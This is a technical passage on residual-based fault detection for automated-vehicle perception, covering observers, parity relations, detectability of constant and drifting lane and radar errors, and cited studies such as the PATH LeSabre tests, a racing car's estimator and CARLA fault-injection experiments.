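Sometimes the engineer knows where a disturbance enters the model but not how large it is. Without a map, the lane's curvature is such a disturbance. It affects the heading error first and the offset one frame later. An unknown-input observer confines the disturbance's effect to certain directions of the residual and discards those directions.

For the lane, this takes one change to the gain matrix. Setting its upper right entry to 1.25 makes the next offset estimate

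ê(k+1) = ê(k) + 1.25 ψ(k) + l r_e(k)

where ψ(k) is the heading that the network reports and r_e is the offset residual. The observer no longer needs its own estimate of the heading to predict the offset. Whatever the bend did to the heading is already in the reported value, so the curvature can't disturb r_e. It still disturbs the heading residual, which the engineer throws away.

The twisted camera mount, which adds 0.01 rad to every reported heading, is still visible in r_e. At a gain of 0.05, it shifts r_e by 0.16 m after one second and eventually by 0.25 m, compared with noise of about 0.055 m. The tar seam disappears from r_e, as it did from r1. Gyro faults also disappear, because they affect the heading in the same way as curvature.

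Chen, Ng and colleagues (2004), in *Testing and Evaluation of Robust Fault Detection and Identification*, give the general construction. They divide faults into one target, which the residual should reveal, and the nuisances, which it should ignore. The gain L keeps the effect of the nuisances within a subspace T of the state space. With M = CT as the matrix of directions in which that subspace can appear in the measurements, they multiply the residual by the projector

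H = I − M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ

which removes those directions. If the target fault acts entirely within T, the projector removes it too. In the lane example, M is the heading direction, so H keeps the offset residual and sets the other to zero.

### How observers and parity relations are related

When the network reports the whole state, the link takes one line. Let p(k) hold the two parity residuals r1 and r2 that compare frame k with frame k+1. Substituting the observer's equation into its own residual gives

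r(k+1) = (A − L) r(k) + p(k)

The observer's residual is a running total of parity residuals, in which each step multiplies the older ones by A − L. If L equals A, the observer retains only the last frame, and its residual is exactly r1 and r2. In the unknown-input observer, the offset residual is the sum of all past values of r1, each multiplied by 1 − l per frame. The twenty-frame sum used earlier gives full weight to twenty values and none to the rest.

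Gustafsson derives the relation for systems whose sensors do not measure every state. The derivation uses a window of N frames, with n_y measurements per frame and n_x states. The engineer subtracts the effect of the known inputs, then estimates the state at the start of the window. Ordinary least squares gives an observer's estimate, and weighting the data by the noise covariance gives the Kalman filter's. Subtracting the measurements that the estimated state would have produced leaves N·n_y model errors.

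The fit uses up n_x degrees of freedom, so n_x independent combinations of these errors are zero whatever the data. Removing them leaves N·n_y − n_x residuals, the same as the number of parity relations. These residuals do not depend on the initial state, so by definition they belong to the parity space. A further projection removes the effect of an unmeasured disturbance. Gustafsson concludes that the two designs are "more or less equivalent" and from then on refers only to parity residuals.

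The proof applies to a filter that restarts in each window with no prior knowledge of the state. A filter in a moving car keeps its estimate from one frame to the next, so practical differences remain.

The jump at the tar seam disappears from a parity residual as soon as the residual's window has passed the seam, but in an observer it fades by a constant factor per frame. The observer also needs to store only its current estimate.

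An engineer tunes a parity relation by choosing a window and a set of weights, and a Kalman filter by choosing the process and measurement noise covariances, Q and R. The choice of Q and R also determines how well the vehicle steers or locates itself. Engineers often raise Q to make an estimate more responsive, but this raises the gain, so the estimate also follows a faulty measurement more quickly. A separate observer with a lower gain, used only for checking, avoids this conflict.

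At start-up, a parity residual is not available until its window is full. An observer gives a residual from the first frame, but an error of 0.5 m in its initial estimate looks like a perception error. With a gain of 0.05, the initial error takes 45 frames, or 2.25 s, to fall to a tenth of its size. A Kalman filter handles this better if its state covariance P starts large, because the innovation covariance S then allows for the poor first estimate.

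### A health monitor on a Buick LeSabre

Chen and colleagues built their unknown-input observers for a Buick LeSabre belonging to PATH, a Californian research programme on automated highways. They checked signals from conventional instruments (engine-speed and manifold-pressure sensors, accelerometers, wheel-speed sensors and a yaw-rate sensor), with no camera or neural network involved. The work is useful here because the team tested the same designs in simulation, on recorded drives and live on a track.

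The team started from a nonlinear simulation with 25 states. They linearised it for straight driving at 20 and 24 m/s and reduced the part that describes forward motion to ten states and five measurements. The linear model differed most from the simulation in the equation for the mass of air in the engine's intake manifold, followed by the equation for engine speed.

They then treated this mismatch as a nuisance fault, so that the observers would ignore it. But a throttle actuator fault acts in the same direction as the manifold mismatch, so an observer that ignored one had to ignore the other. The manifold pressure sensor fault posed a similar conflict, and they moved both faults to separate parity equations. The lane's unknown curvature hides a gyro fault for the same reason.

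In the recorded drives, the real car didn't match the simulation even when nothing was supposed to be wrong. The accelerometer, for example, read an average of 0.56 m/s² while the car held a constant speed. The team subtracted this figure and fitted similar corrections for manifold pressure, engine speed and the throttle command. They defined the corrected readings as fault-free, so the monitor checks only for later changes. This was a reasonable way to continue the tests, but the accelerometer's existing bias was more than half the size of the 1 m/s² fault they later injected.

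In the live tests, a laptop received commands and measurements from the car every 21 ms and added artificial biases to them. These included 175 rpm on the engine speed, 1 m/s² on the acceleration and about 2.2 m/s on the sum of the two front wheel speeds. Chen and colleagues scaled each residual so that its corresponding fault would bring it to one. In four separate runs, they drove at a constant 22 m/s, accelerated from 20 to 28 m/s, slowed from 24 to 18 m/s, and sped up and slowed down again. In each case the matching residual became large, while the other residual in the pair stayed small apart from brief transients.

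The residuals also rose without a fault. When the driver's controller opened the throttle to accelerate from 20 to 28 m/s, the wheel-speed residuals reached 0.45. The threshold must be higher than that to avoid a false alarm, so a wheel-speed fault less than about half the size of the injected one could go undetected. Three of the six observers also produced spikes when the throttle was nearly closed, because the simulation described the engine poorly there. All six observers worked only in third gear.

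The team tested one real disturbance in this series by pressing the brake pedal at 24 m/s without sending the brake input to the monitor. The brake residual rose sharply and fell when the driver released the pedal. Later tests covered the complete monitor, including the steering, and the car's own computer injected faults so that the controller would react to them. Chen and colleagues report that the monitor detected and identified faults despite noise and modelling errors.

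They argue that a bias added by software is equivalent to one from a broken sensor, because the monitor receives the same numbers either way. They add that the artificial fault must resemble the way the sensor actually fails. A constant bias imitates a faulty accelerometer fairly well. For a lane network, it can represent the error from a twisted mount but not a two-second excursion along a seam, so the LeSabre results are little evidence of how well the same observers would catch the network's own mistakes.

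### Residuals at racing speed

The autonomous racing car in *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* uses the same ideas at more than twice the LeSabre's top test speed. It estimates its state with an extended Kalman filter, which handles a nonlinear model by linearising it around the current estimate. The filter uses gyro and accelerometer readings for its prediction. It then corrects position with satellite positioning and lidar map matching, and velocity with wheel measurements and an optical sensor pointed down at the track.

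The filter has to account for late measurements. At the car's top speed of 256.3 km/h, a position that arrives 50 ms late is 3.6 m behind the car. Without correction, this delay would produce a residual of that size even if both instruments were healthy. The filter keeps a short history of past states and compares each measurement with the state closest to the time the sensor took it. It discards measurements older than this history.

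It also reduces the influence of outliers. It divides each residual by the sensor's nominal noise, gives full weight to those below a limit, and reduces the weight of larger ones in proportion to how far they exceed it. The published formula multiplies the noise covariance by this weight, which would increase an outlier's influence on the filter. Dividing by the weight would have the intended effect, so this is probably an error in the text.

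Over a lap with the car near its top speed, the sideways position residual generally stayed within 0.3 m and the lengthwise one within about 2 m. Timing errors may explain part of the difference, since the car covers 2 m in 28 ms. The heading residual stayed within about 0.06 rad when measured against the satellite heading and 0.01 rad against the lidar heading. These figures show roughly the normal scatter for a well-instrumented car on a mapped track.

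The safety monitor applies the two thresholds described earlier to these residuals. It reacts only when a set share of the samples in a sliding window exceeds a threshold, so a single spike has no effect. A residual from the optical velocity sensor above the higher threshold is enough on its own to stop the car, whereas the satellite and lidar positions can each substitute for the other.

Two other checks run alongside this one. The first compares the optical sensor's speed with the wheels' and with the estimator's, and triggers a stop if either difference is too large. The second triggers a stop if the car loses its inertial sensors, its wheel speeds or both sources of position. The car follows the most cautious of the three results. In degraded mode it drives more slowly with tighter limits, and in an emergency it brakes while trying to hold its heading.

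The paper describes the thresholds as platform-dependent and gives no values for them. Its validation covers prediction, overtaking, recovery from a spin and transfer to other circuits, so it offers little evidence of how reliably the monitor detects a faulty sensor. Neural networks help predict and plan the car's motion, but the paper describes none involved in the position and velocity measurements that the monitor checks.

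The design checks lidar positions against a prediction from an estimator that also uses those positions. This weakness would matter more with a learned localiser. If the lidar positions drift slowly enough, the estimate drifts with them and the lidar residual stays small. The satellite residual then grows, even though the satellite receiver is working. The monitor would correctly slow the car down, but an engineer who read the residuals one by one would suspect the wrong sensor. Computing a separate prediction for each source, without that source's own measurements, would avoid the problem but require more filters.

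## Which perception errors a residual can and cannot show

The first premise is that the errors that matter disturb the residual. Whether a particular error does so depends on how it changes from frame to frame as well as on its size. When the network reports the whole state, as in the lane example, the vehicle's true motion cancels from the parity relations r1 and r2. Noise aside, an error f(k) in the reports leaves

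p(k) = f(k+1) − A f(k)

The second term is the result of running the model on f(k) for one frame with no input. If the error changes in exactly that way, p is zero. The reports are then wrong, but they describe a path that a real car could have taken.

### Detectable and strongly detectable faults

Control theory has two standard terms, strongly and weakly detectable, for whether a residual keeps responding to a constant fault. The transfer function from the fault to the residual describes how the residual responds to any pattern of fault over time. Nyberg calls a fault detectable in a residual if this function is not zero, and strongly detectable if it is also non-zero at z = 1, which gives the response to a constant fault after the transients have died away. A weakly detectable fault is detectable but not strongly detectable. It disturbs the residual when it changes, but if it stays constant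 it leaves only a short pulse.

These definitions concern one residual, so a different design might do better. Nyberg and Nielsen (2000), in *A Universal Chow-Willsky Scheme and Detectability Criteria*, therefore give conditions on the system itself, which show whether any linear residual could detect the fault. The conditions use the stacked window of measurements from the parity construction, with two terms added:

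Y − HU = O x(k) + H_d V + H_f F

V holds the unmeasured disturbances over the window, and F holds the fault values. A usable set of weights w must cancel both the state and the disturbances, so wᵀO = 0 and wᵀH_d = 0. The fault is detectable if at least one such w leaves wᵀH_f non-zero. This means the fault must affect the measurements differently from the state and the disturbances.

For a fault to be strongly detectable, wᵀH_f F must still be non-zero when F is a column of equal values. (Faults that drive their own dynamics add another term, but an error added to a sensor reading does not.) Again, raising the window's order beyond n, the number of states, can't make a weakly detectable fault strongly detectable.

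Weak detectability often arises when the system contains an integration, where one state accumulates another, as the lane offset accumulates the heading error. But Nyberg's *Criterions for Detectability and Strong Detectability of Faults in Linear Systems* shows that an integration is neither necessary nor sufficient for weak detectability. In one example without an integration, two sensors share a disturbance that cancels only in the difference between their readings. A constant fault eventually adds the same amount to both readings, so it cancels too. The lane model, by contrast, contains two integrations, yet the constant heading error from a twisted camera mount is strongly detectable.

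### The residual left by a constant error

The observer equations from the previous section give the size of the lasting residual. For a constant sensor fault f, the estimation error settles at a value ε̄ that no longer changes from one frame to the next, so

ε̄ = (A − LC) ε̄ − L f

Collecting the terms in ε̄ gives (I − A + LC) ε̄ = −L f. The matrix on the left has an inverse because every eigenvalue of A − LC is smaller than one in magnitude. The residual is Cε̄ + f, and therefore

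r = [I − C(I − A + LC)⁻¹L] f

If the network reports every state, C is the identity matrix. Writing the first I in the brackets as (I − A + L)⁻¹(I − A + L) and subtracting then leaves

r = (I − A + L)⁻¹ (I − A) f

For the lane, (I − A) f has entries −1.25 f_ψ and 0, where f_ψ is the heading part of the error. The offset part does not appear, so a constant offset error leaves no lasting residual, whether it is 3 cm or 3 m and whatever gain the engineer chooses. A constant heading error does leave one. With a gain of l on both states, the lasting offset residual is −1.25 f_ψ / l, which agrees in size with the 0.25 m found earlier for the twisted mount.

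When C is not the identity, the lasting residual is zero exactly when some state x satisfies both Ax = x and Cx = f. Such a state stays constant without input and would by itself produce the readings f. For example, a car parallel to the lane and half a metre from its centre is in such a state. The observer's estimate has settled on that car instead of the real one, and no later measurement contradicts the estimate.

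The same thing happens in systems that have nothing to do with lanes. In 1994, Chen and Patton asked whether any residual could strongly detect a fault in the first sensor of an inverted pendulum model. Nyberg applied the strong detectability condition to the model and found that none can. Judging by the equations, that sensor seems to measure the cart's position along the track, which does not affect the cart's motion.

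Gustafsson encountered the problem in a simulated F-16 when he added a constant error of one metre to the altitude sensor, about a hundred times the standard deviation of its noise. The residual was zero apart from noise, and the detection rate was 5%, the same as the false alarm rate. He explains that nothing on the aircraft model measures absolute height. Similarly, in the lane example, the gyro, the wheel sensors and any accelerometer measure how the car moves but not where the paint is.

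### Jumps, drifts and drifts with a matching heading

The next table applies the formula for p(k) to four errors. It assumes the same scatter as before, so the standard deviation is 0.071 m for r1 and 0.0071 rad for r2.

| Error in the reports | Effect at onset | Effect in each later frame | Largest effect in one frame, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset wrong by a constant 0.3 m | 0.3 m in r1 | None | 4.2 |
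| Offset jumps 3.5 m, to the next lane's line | 3.5 m in r1 | None | 49 |
| Offset drifts at 0.06 m/s, heading correct | 0.003 m in r1 | 0.003 m in r1 | 0.04 |
| Same drift, heading wrong by 0.0024 rad | 0.0024 rad in r2 | None | 0.34 |

The constant offset error shows up only when it begins, as a pulse. The pulse stays in the one-second sum of r1 for twenty frames. In an observer with a gain of 0.05, it decays and is smaller than the noise after about 1.7 seconds. An offset that was already present when the system started produces no pulse.

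A jump to the wrong lane line is obvious in r1, but only for a single frame. A monitor that waits for several samples above the threshold, as the racing car's does, would miss the jump if it used r1. An alarm for jumps has to stay on until something else confirms the position. The alarm also has to allow for ordinary lane changes, because the reported offset jumps by a lane's width when the car crosses the line and the network starts measuring from the new lane's centre.

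A pulse also doesn't show whether an error has started or ended. If the network has been wrong by 0.3 m since start-up and then recovers, the recovery produces a pulse as large as the one at the start of a new 0.3 m error, and nothing later in the residual shows which it was. The pulse does show that the reports before and after it can't both be right.

The third error in the table is a drift of 0.06 m/s. It shifts the one-second sum by 0.06 m, which is too small for any reasonable threshold to detect against noise of 0.076 m. Unlike the first two errors, it disturbs r1 for as long as it lasts, so a longer sum helps. Over five seconds the shift is 0.3 m and the noise 0.094 m, a ratio of 3.2. Over ten seconds the ratio rises to 5.3, but by then the reported offset is wrong by 0.6 m, and a 1.8 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side.

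A longer sum also requires accurate camera alignment, because a constant heading error of 0.0024 rad (0.14 degrees) disturbs r1 by as much per frame as the drift does. To detect the drift, an engineer has to know the camera's mounting angle to within less than 0.14 degrees. If the drift stops at 0.3 m and the offset error then stays constant, even a five-second sum returns to zero five seconds later.

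If the network reports the heading that matches its drift, r1 vanishes, as it did with the tar seam. The drift is 0.003 m sideways per frame and the vehicle travels 1.25 m per frame, so the matching heading is 0.0024 rad. This heading step is only about an eighth as large as the tar seam's, and the single pulse it leaves in r2 is about a third of the noise.

In principle an engineer could still find the small step by averaging many headings before and after it. With ten seconds of frames on each side, a perfect gyro and exactly known curvature, the step would be almost five standard deviations above the noise. However, a gyro bias of 0.014 degrees per second or a 0.6% error in the mapped curvature of a 600 m bend produces the same signal, so a residual this small reflects errors in the gyro and the map as much as errors in the network.

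Slow drift is also a known problem in aircraft systems that combine satellite and inertial navigation. In *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*, Lee and O'Laughlin simulated an airliner while the error in the measured distance to one satellite grew at a steady rate. They chose a period when too few satellites were in view for the receiver's usual cross-check. When the error grew at 2 m/s, the innovation rose well beyond its standard deviation, but at 0.2 m/s or less it hardly exceeded one or two standard deviations because the filter had absorbed the drift, as in the earlier gating example.

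They also tested two methods designed for such errors. One compares the full position solution with solutions that each leave out one satellite, and the other averages innovations for up to half an hour. Both detected a drift of 0.1 m/s after about 25 minutes, when the distance was off by about 150 m. That was soon enough for the type of aircraft approach they considered, which allows a horizontal position error of up to 555 m. The runs shown had no measurement noise, so the results look slightly better than they would with noise. Detection would have to be much faster for a car, which reaches the edge of its lane in 14 seconds when drifting at 0.06 m/s.

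### A lidar in a tunnel

A lidar localiser has the same blind spot in map coordinates. Suppose a tunnel has identical emergency bays 50 m apart and the localiser confuses one with the next. The along-track relation gives a residual of 50 m for one frame. After that, the position error is constant, so each change in position matches the wheel measurements and the residual stays near zero.

A slow slip is harder to catch even while it is happening. Scan matching looks for the rotation and shift that bring the points of a new scan closest to the surfaces of an earlier scan or a map. A common version measures each point's distance from the matching surface along that surface's normal, the direction at right angles to it. In a straight, smooth tunnel, every wall's normal is at right angles to the tunnel's axis, so sliding the whole scan along the axis changes none of these distances, and the fit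 remains as good as before.

In *LiLi*, Hulchuk, Bayer and Faigl (2026) call this degeneracy, meaning that a continuous range of alignments fits about equally well. The usual test uses a matrix called the Hessian, which describes how steeply the misfit rises around the best alignment. In corridors and tunnels, this matrix becomes nearly singular (*SA-LIVO*, 2026), so the misfit hardly rises in some direction. Hulchuk and colleagues argue that the test is sensitive to noise because it assumes that each point keeps its original match. Their method nudges the solution, runs the matching again and checks whether the solution returns to the same place. On synthetic scans, it halved the alignment error compared with the Hessian test. It also completed a 430 m round trip in a tunnel on which the Hessian-based version failed.

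A degeneracy test complements a residual because it depends on the shape of the surroundings, so it can warn that the along-track position is unreliable before any error has built up. It can't show whether there is an error. Checking the position against the wheels through the along-track relation can, but a 1% error in the assumed tyre radius produces the same residual as a localiser that loses 1% of the distance travelled. Calibrating the wheels against satellite positions before the tunnel would reduce this ambiguity.

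### When the car steers by the wrong offset

So far the error has not affected the car's path. In a car that keeps itself in lane it does, because a controller steers to bring the reported offset to zero. Suppose the network begins to report an offset 0.3 m too far to the left while the car is in the middle of the lane. This causes a pulse in the residual, and the controller steers gently to the right. The gyro measures the turn, the model predicts the resulting movement, and the reported offset shrinks as predicted. A few seconds later the car is driving straight, 0.3 m to the right of the centre.

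Every value on board now looks normal. The steering is centred, and the reported offset, reported heading, gyro reading and residual are all zero. The controller hasn't changed the residual, because steering is an input and inputs cancel from the observer's error equation. But it has removed the reported offset of 0.3 m, which a driver or engineer watching the display might have questioned.

If the reported offset drifts and the reported heading has a matching error, the car doesn't settle. The controller holds both reported values at zero while the car actually points 0.0024 rad to the right and moves towards the line at 0.06 m/s. If only the offset drifts and the reported heading is correct, the car appears in the log to point slightly to the right for ten seconds without moving right, and r1 adds up this mismatch.

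A fatal crash in 2018 shows that a lane-keeping system can follow lines that do not mark its lane. A Tesla Model X was driving with Autopilot engaged on a motorway in Mountain View, California. It moved left into the gore, the paved wedge between the main carriageway and an exit ramp, and hit a damaged crash cushion at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), lists the probable cause as Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of system limitations, and the driver failing to respond, probably because of distraction by a phone game.

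GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, a trade-press account of the findings, adds that the system had lost the lane lines and begun to follow lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before the impact, it was tracking both edge lines of the gore, with the car nearly centred between them. The published summaries contain no residuals, so we can only infer what a motion check would have shown. The change from one set of lines to another might have caused a pulse in the residual. Over the last 100 m or so, the residual would probably have stayed small, because the car was nearly centred between two real painted lines.

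### Adding an absolute reference

A quiet residual is poor evidence that the car is where the network puts it, because the residual cannot detect a smooth, self-consistent error, which the controller will follow all the way to the edge of the lane. The residual does detect jumps, but a filter already rejects many of them. The check is still worth keeping, because a controller that acts on a 3.5 m jump can swerve into the next lane, and the residual also catches a twisted mount that drifts slowly out of alignment. How serious the limitation is for a given network depends on how often the network's errors are smooth, which an engineer can only learn by comparing its reports with surveyed positions.

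A better way to detect the constant error is to add a measurement tied to the road, such as a second source for the offset. This gives the measurement map C a third row. With only the network's offset reading, a displaced car could explain the error, but a displaced car would shift both readings. Since only the network's has shifted, no state fits the measurements, and the error becomes strongly detectable. A deliberate manoeuvre could not achieve this, because inputs cancel from p(k) however the car moves.

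Bhatti similarly writes in *Improved integrity algorithms for integrated GPS/INS systems* that checking the consistency of a satellite receiver's data requires redundant measurements, which an external aid can provide. The possible aids for a car differ in what they contribute.

A satellite receiver gives the car's position on the Earth and a lane-level map gives the lane's, so the car's offset from the lane can be calculated without the camera. Lee and O'Laughlin describe satellite and inertial errors as complementary. Satellite positions are noisy from moment to moment but stay accurate over time, whereas inertial errors are smooth but grow. Comparing this offset with the camera's therefore covers the slow errors that the gyro misses.

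The comparison's usefulness depends on how precise the satellite offset is. If the satellite offset has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, a camera error of 0.3 m stands out by 2.7 standard deviations in each comparison. If the standard deviation is 1 m, the same error stands out by only 0.3, and averaging helps only if the satellite error changes over the averaging period. The comparison also fails in tunnels and where a road crew has repainted the lanes since the survey.

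**A map without a satellite position.** The map already supplies the curvature in r2, but curvature alone doesn't determine the car's sideways position. To find that position, the car needs to measure its distance from a mapped object, such as a sign or a barrier, preferably with a different sensor.

**The second lane line.** If the network reports the distances d_L and d_R from the car's centre to the left and right lines, they must add up to the lane width W:

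r = d_L + d_R − W

This relation holds within a single frame and needs no model of the car's motion. If the network mistakes a tar seam 0.3 m inside the left line for the line itself, the residual stays at −0.3 m while the mistake lasts. With a scatter of 0.05 m in each distance, that is 4.2 standard deviations in every frame, whereas r1 reached that ratio only once.

But both distances come from the same image and the same network. If an error moves both lines sideways by the same amount, as when a camera shifts in its mount, one distance grows as much as the other shrinks, and the calculated width stays the same. At Mountain View both lines were present, so a width check would have helped only where the gore was clearly wider or narrower than a lane.

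In tunnels, some lidar estimators ignore scan matching in the degenerate direction. This keeps them stable, but *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM* (2026) points out that it adds no information about that direction, so odometry alone can't reliably correct the accumulated drift. To correct it, the robot has to return to a place it has already mapped. A car driving once through a road tunnel doesn't return to such a place, but a mapped junction or the tunnel's exit could serve instead.

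*DGV-DLIVO* (2026), a system for hydropower tunnels, uses cameras to estimate motion along the tunnel's axis and lidar for the other directions, where lidar is already accurate. This limits the harm from a poor visual estimate. But cameras used this way, like wheel odometry, measure only changes in position, so they cannot correct a position error that was already present at the tunnel entrance.

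Aviation engineers express the remaining risk as a protection level, the largest position error that could go undetected with more than a stated small probability. Lee and O'Laughlin use a probability of one in a thousand. For a constant lane offset, a motion model alone gives no finite protection level, because an offset of any size goes undetected once its onset is over. Adding an absolute reference makes the protection level finite, and its size then depends largely on the reference's accuracy.

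## Checking detections of other road users, whose motion is unknown

The checks so far compare perception outputs with the car's own movement, which its gyro and wheel sensors measure. The distance to another vehicle also depends on what that vehicle's driver does, which nothing on board measures. The other vehicle's acceleration is therefore an unknown input, and unlike the lane's curvature, it can't be obtained from a map.

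Rajamani, Shrivastava and colleagues (2001), in *Fault Diagnostics for Intelligent Vehicle Applications*, met this problem on the Safetruck, a lorry tractor unit that the University of Minnesota had fitted with sensors and automatic controls. They checked its satellite receiver, lateral accelerometer and yaw-rate gyro against a model of the truck's sideways motion. From the residuals, they could detect a failure in any of the three and identify which one had failed. The truck also carried a forward-looking radar, which measured the distance, relative speed and direction of up to 12 objects. They concluded that model-based methods would not work for the radar unless the vehicles exchanged data about their motion.

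That is true of any check that has to predict what the other driver will do. However, one useful relation needs no such prediction.

### The relation that survives

Let R be the distance to the vehicle ahead, and let Ṙ be the range rate, which is the speed at which that distance changes. A radar measures the range rate separately from the distance, through the Doppler shift of the returning signal. With a_T for the acceleration of the vehicle ahead (the target) and a_E for that of the car carrying the radar,

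R(k+1) = R(k) + dt Ṙ(k) + ½ dt² (a_T − a_E)

Ṙ(k+1) = Ṙ(k) + dt (a_T − a_E)

An accelerometer supplies a_E. To keep the example simple, suppose that the car carrying the radar holds its speed, so a_E is zero. Leaving out the unknown a_T then gives two checks:

r_R = R(k+1) − R(k) − dt Ṙ(k)

r_V = Ṙ(k+1) − Ṙ(k)

If the target brakes at 9 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road, both residuals shift even though the radar has no fault. At 20 Hz, r_R shifts by ½ × 0.05² × 9 = 0.011 m and r_V by 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 m/s. The table compares these shifts with the noise, assuming independent errors of 0.1 m in distance and 0.1 m/s in range rate.

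| Check | Shift from hard braking | Noise | Shift divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance against range rate, one frame | 0.011 m | 0.14 m | 0.08 |
| Distance against range rate, summed over 1 s | 0.22 m | 0.14 m | 1.6 |
| Range rate against its previous value, one frame | 0.45 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 3.2 |
| Range rate against its value 1 s earlier | 9 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 64 |

An engineer can therefore check another vehicle's position against its speed, but can check its speed only against vehicles' physical limits.

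The shift of 0.22 m in the one-second sum is avoidable. Using the average of the two range rates gives

r = R(k+1) − R(k) − dt [Ṙ(k) + Ṙ(k+1)] / 2

This residual is zero for any acceleration that stays constant during the step. If the target starts to brake hard partway through a step, the error is at most 3 mm. Two frames of two measurements give two parity relations, as in the lane example, and eliminating the unknown acceleration uses one of them. The remaining relation is quite sensitive, since a constant error of 0.5 m/s in the range rate shifts the one-second sum by 0.5 m, or 3.5 standard deviations.

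The relation can't detect a constant error in distance, which cancels as the constant lane offset did. It also can't detect an error that looks like plausible driving. For example, the perception system might report that the vehicle ahead is braking at 5 m/s² when it is holding its speed, with the reported distance shrinking to match. Both checks would pass, although the distance would be wrong by 10 m after two seconds.

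With a single camera, even the remaining relation, between distance and range rate, may not reveal an error. If a network estimates distance from a vehicle's apparent size and uses a width for a van that is 10% too small, every distance it reports is 10% too short. Any range rate calculated from those distances is also 10% too small, so the two agree despite the error.

### Limits on acceleration

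Rajamani and colleagues used one kind of check on speed. They combined the radar readings with the truck's own speed and acceleration to estimate how fast the target was moving and accelerating. They used the target's speed to estimate which gear it was probably in, and the gear to estimate how hard it could accelerate. The rules used fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to one category and partly to the next.

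In a test behind a minivan, the researchers added an abrupt change of about 1 m/s to the range rate while the minivan was travelling at nearly 40 mph (64 km/h). The resulting acceleration estimate was unreasonable at that speed, so the rules indicated a fault. Earlier in the run, the rules had accepted an acceleration of 2 m/s² at about 10 mph as normal driving.

A smaller jump would be hard to separate from real braking. With the noise assumed above, a threshold on r_V has to allow 0.45 m/s for braking and perhaps another 0.42 m/s (three standard deviations) for noise. The injected jump of 1 m/s is only slightly larger than the total of 0.87 m/s.

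Rajamani and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for abrupt failures that occur while the radar is tracking something. Their rules also appear to accept any deceleration, because the published table groups deceleration with very gentle acceleration. If so, a false reading that imitated braking would pass and could make an automated truck brake for no reason.

Limits on motion can also be used to check the class that the network assigns to an object. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, published in 2023, introduces PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's track fits its assigned class. In tests on real and simulated data, it detected 99% of attacks by adversaries who had adapted to the defence, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The check requires knowledge only of how people and cars can move, not of what a particular one will do next. However, if 5% of ordinary road users triggered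 an alarm, a car in city traffic would have several false alarms a minute.

### Injected errors in simulated traffic

In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) measured how well such checks work for different kinds of error. Their monitor has two parts. The first divides the surroundings into a grid, marks the cells that contain lidar points and compares them with the reported objects. An object reported over empty cells may be false, and occupied cells with no reported object may mean the perception system missed something.

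The second part checks each object's motion history. It calculates the object's acceleration and turn rate from the speeds and headings reported in two successive frames, then uses these values to predict the second position from the first. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction misses the reported position by more than the combined margins of error, or if the object would have had to accelerate or brake at more than 7 m/s² or turn faster than 90 degrees in 0.2 s. Calculating the acceleration from the reports deals with the unknown input in much the same way as averaging two range rates.

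They ran most of their tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They took the simulator's true list of objects, added errors and passed the altered list to the monitor. One scene had pedestrians crossing a residential street at random, and the other was a city junction with pedestrians and vehicles. The table gives the error size above which each part of the monitor detected errors reliably. For position errors, this meant detecting at least 90% of them.

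| Injected error | Motion-history check | Lidar grid check |
|---|---|---|
| Position, in occasional frames | 0.4 m | Similar to permanent errors, but about 90% at the junction |
| Position, permanent | Not detectable | 0.4 m with 0.2 m cells, 0.7 m with 0.5 m cells |
| Speed, in occasional frames | 2 m/s | Not detectable |
| Speed, permanent | 6 m/s | Not detectable |

The motion-history check detected more than 95% of occasional position errors above 0.4 m. It performed worse as the errors became more frequent, because an error that lasts several frames increasingly resembles a permanent one.

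Their formula for the smallest detectable jump in speed explains the figure of 2 m/s. It adds a margin for noise to the speed change that the acceleration limit allows. At intervals of 0.05 to 0.1 s, the limit allows a change of 0.35 to 0.7 m/s. If each speed is uncertain by 1 m/s, the margin is 1.4 m/s and the total is about 1.8 to 2.1 m/s. Most of that total is the noise margin, so a stricter acceleration limit would hardly reduce it.

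The figure for permanent speed errors is high because the check compares neighbouring frames, and an error of 6 m/s moves the predicted position by only 0.3 to 0.6 m between them. Buerkle and colleagues note that a longer interval usually helps. Over one second, an error of 1 m/s would move the prediction by 1 m. But their settings allow for an error of 10 degrees in an object's heading, which at 15 m/s would move the prediction 2.6 m sideways in the same second. A longer check would have to rely mainly on motion along the object's path, where the same heading error has much less effect.

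They treated errors of about 1 m in position and 3 m/s in speed as typical of those that endanger safety. The combined monitor detected errors of this size, except for permanent speed errors. Its false-alarm rate was also low, at under 0.5% for the motion-history check in the pedestrian scene. But at 0.5% per check, checking ten objects at 20 Hz would still produce one false alarm every second.

The results provide little evidence of how a real network fails, because the errors were added artificially to a perfect list. The only real sensor data came from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and was used to test the grid check against permanent position errors. The check detected at most about 90% of them, because other objects partly or fully hid some targets from the lidar.

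### When the speed comes from a tracker

In the simulation, position and speed were separate quantities. With a camera or an ordinary lidar, the speed usually comes from a tracker, an algorithm that links detections of the same object over time and estimates its speed from changes in position. The tracker has its own motion model, so a residual calculated from its output partly tests that model.

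Consider a simple tracker that assumes constant speed. It predicts each new distance and calculates the innovation ν. It then adds 0.2 ν to its distance estimate R̂ and 0.02 ν/dt to its estimate V̂ of the range rate. Comparing its distance with its range rate gives

R̂(k+1) − R̂(k) − dt V̂(k) = 0.2 ν(k+1)

The two estimates differ by a fifth of the innovation, so if the distance reported by the detector suddenly jumps by 1 m, the residual is only 0.2 m.

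Using the innovation restores the full metre, but the innovation also responds to real braking. When the target brakes at 9 m/s², the estimated range rate has to change by 0.45 m/s each frame. With these gains, that requires an innovation of about 1.1 m, which the tracker approaches after two seconds of braking. Even a perfect detector would therefore produce an innovation about a hundred times the 0.011 m in the direct check. A higher gain would reduce this innovation, but the tracker would then follow wrong detections more quickly.

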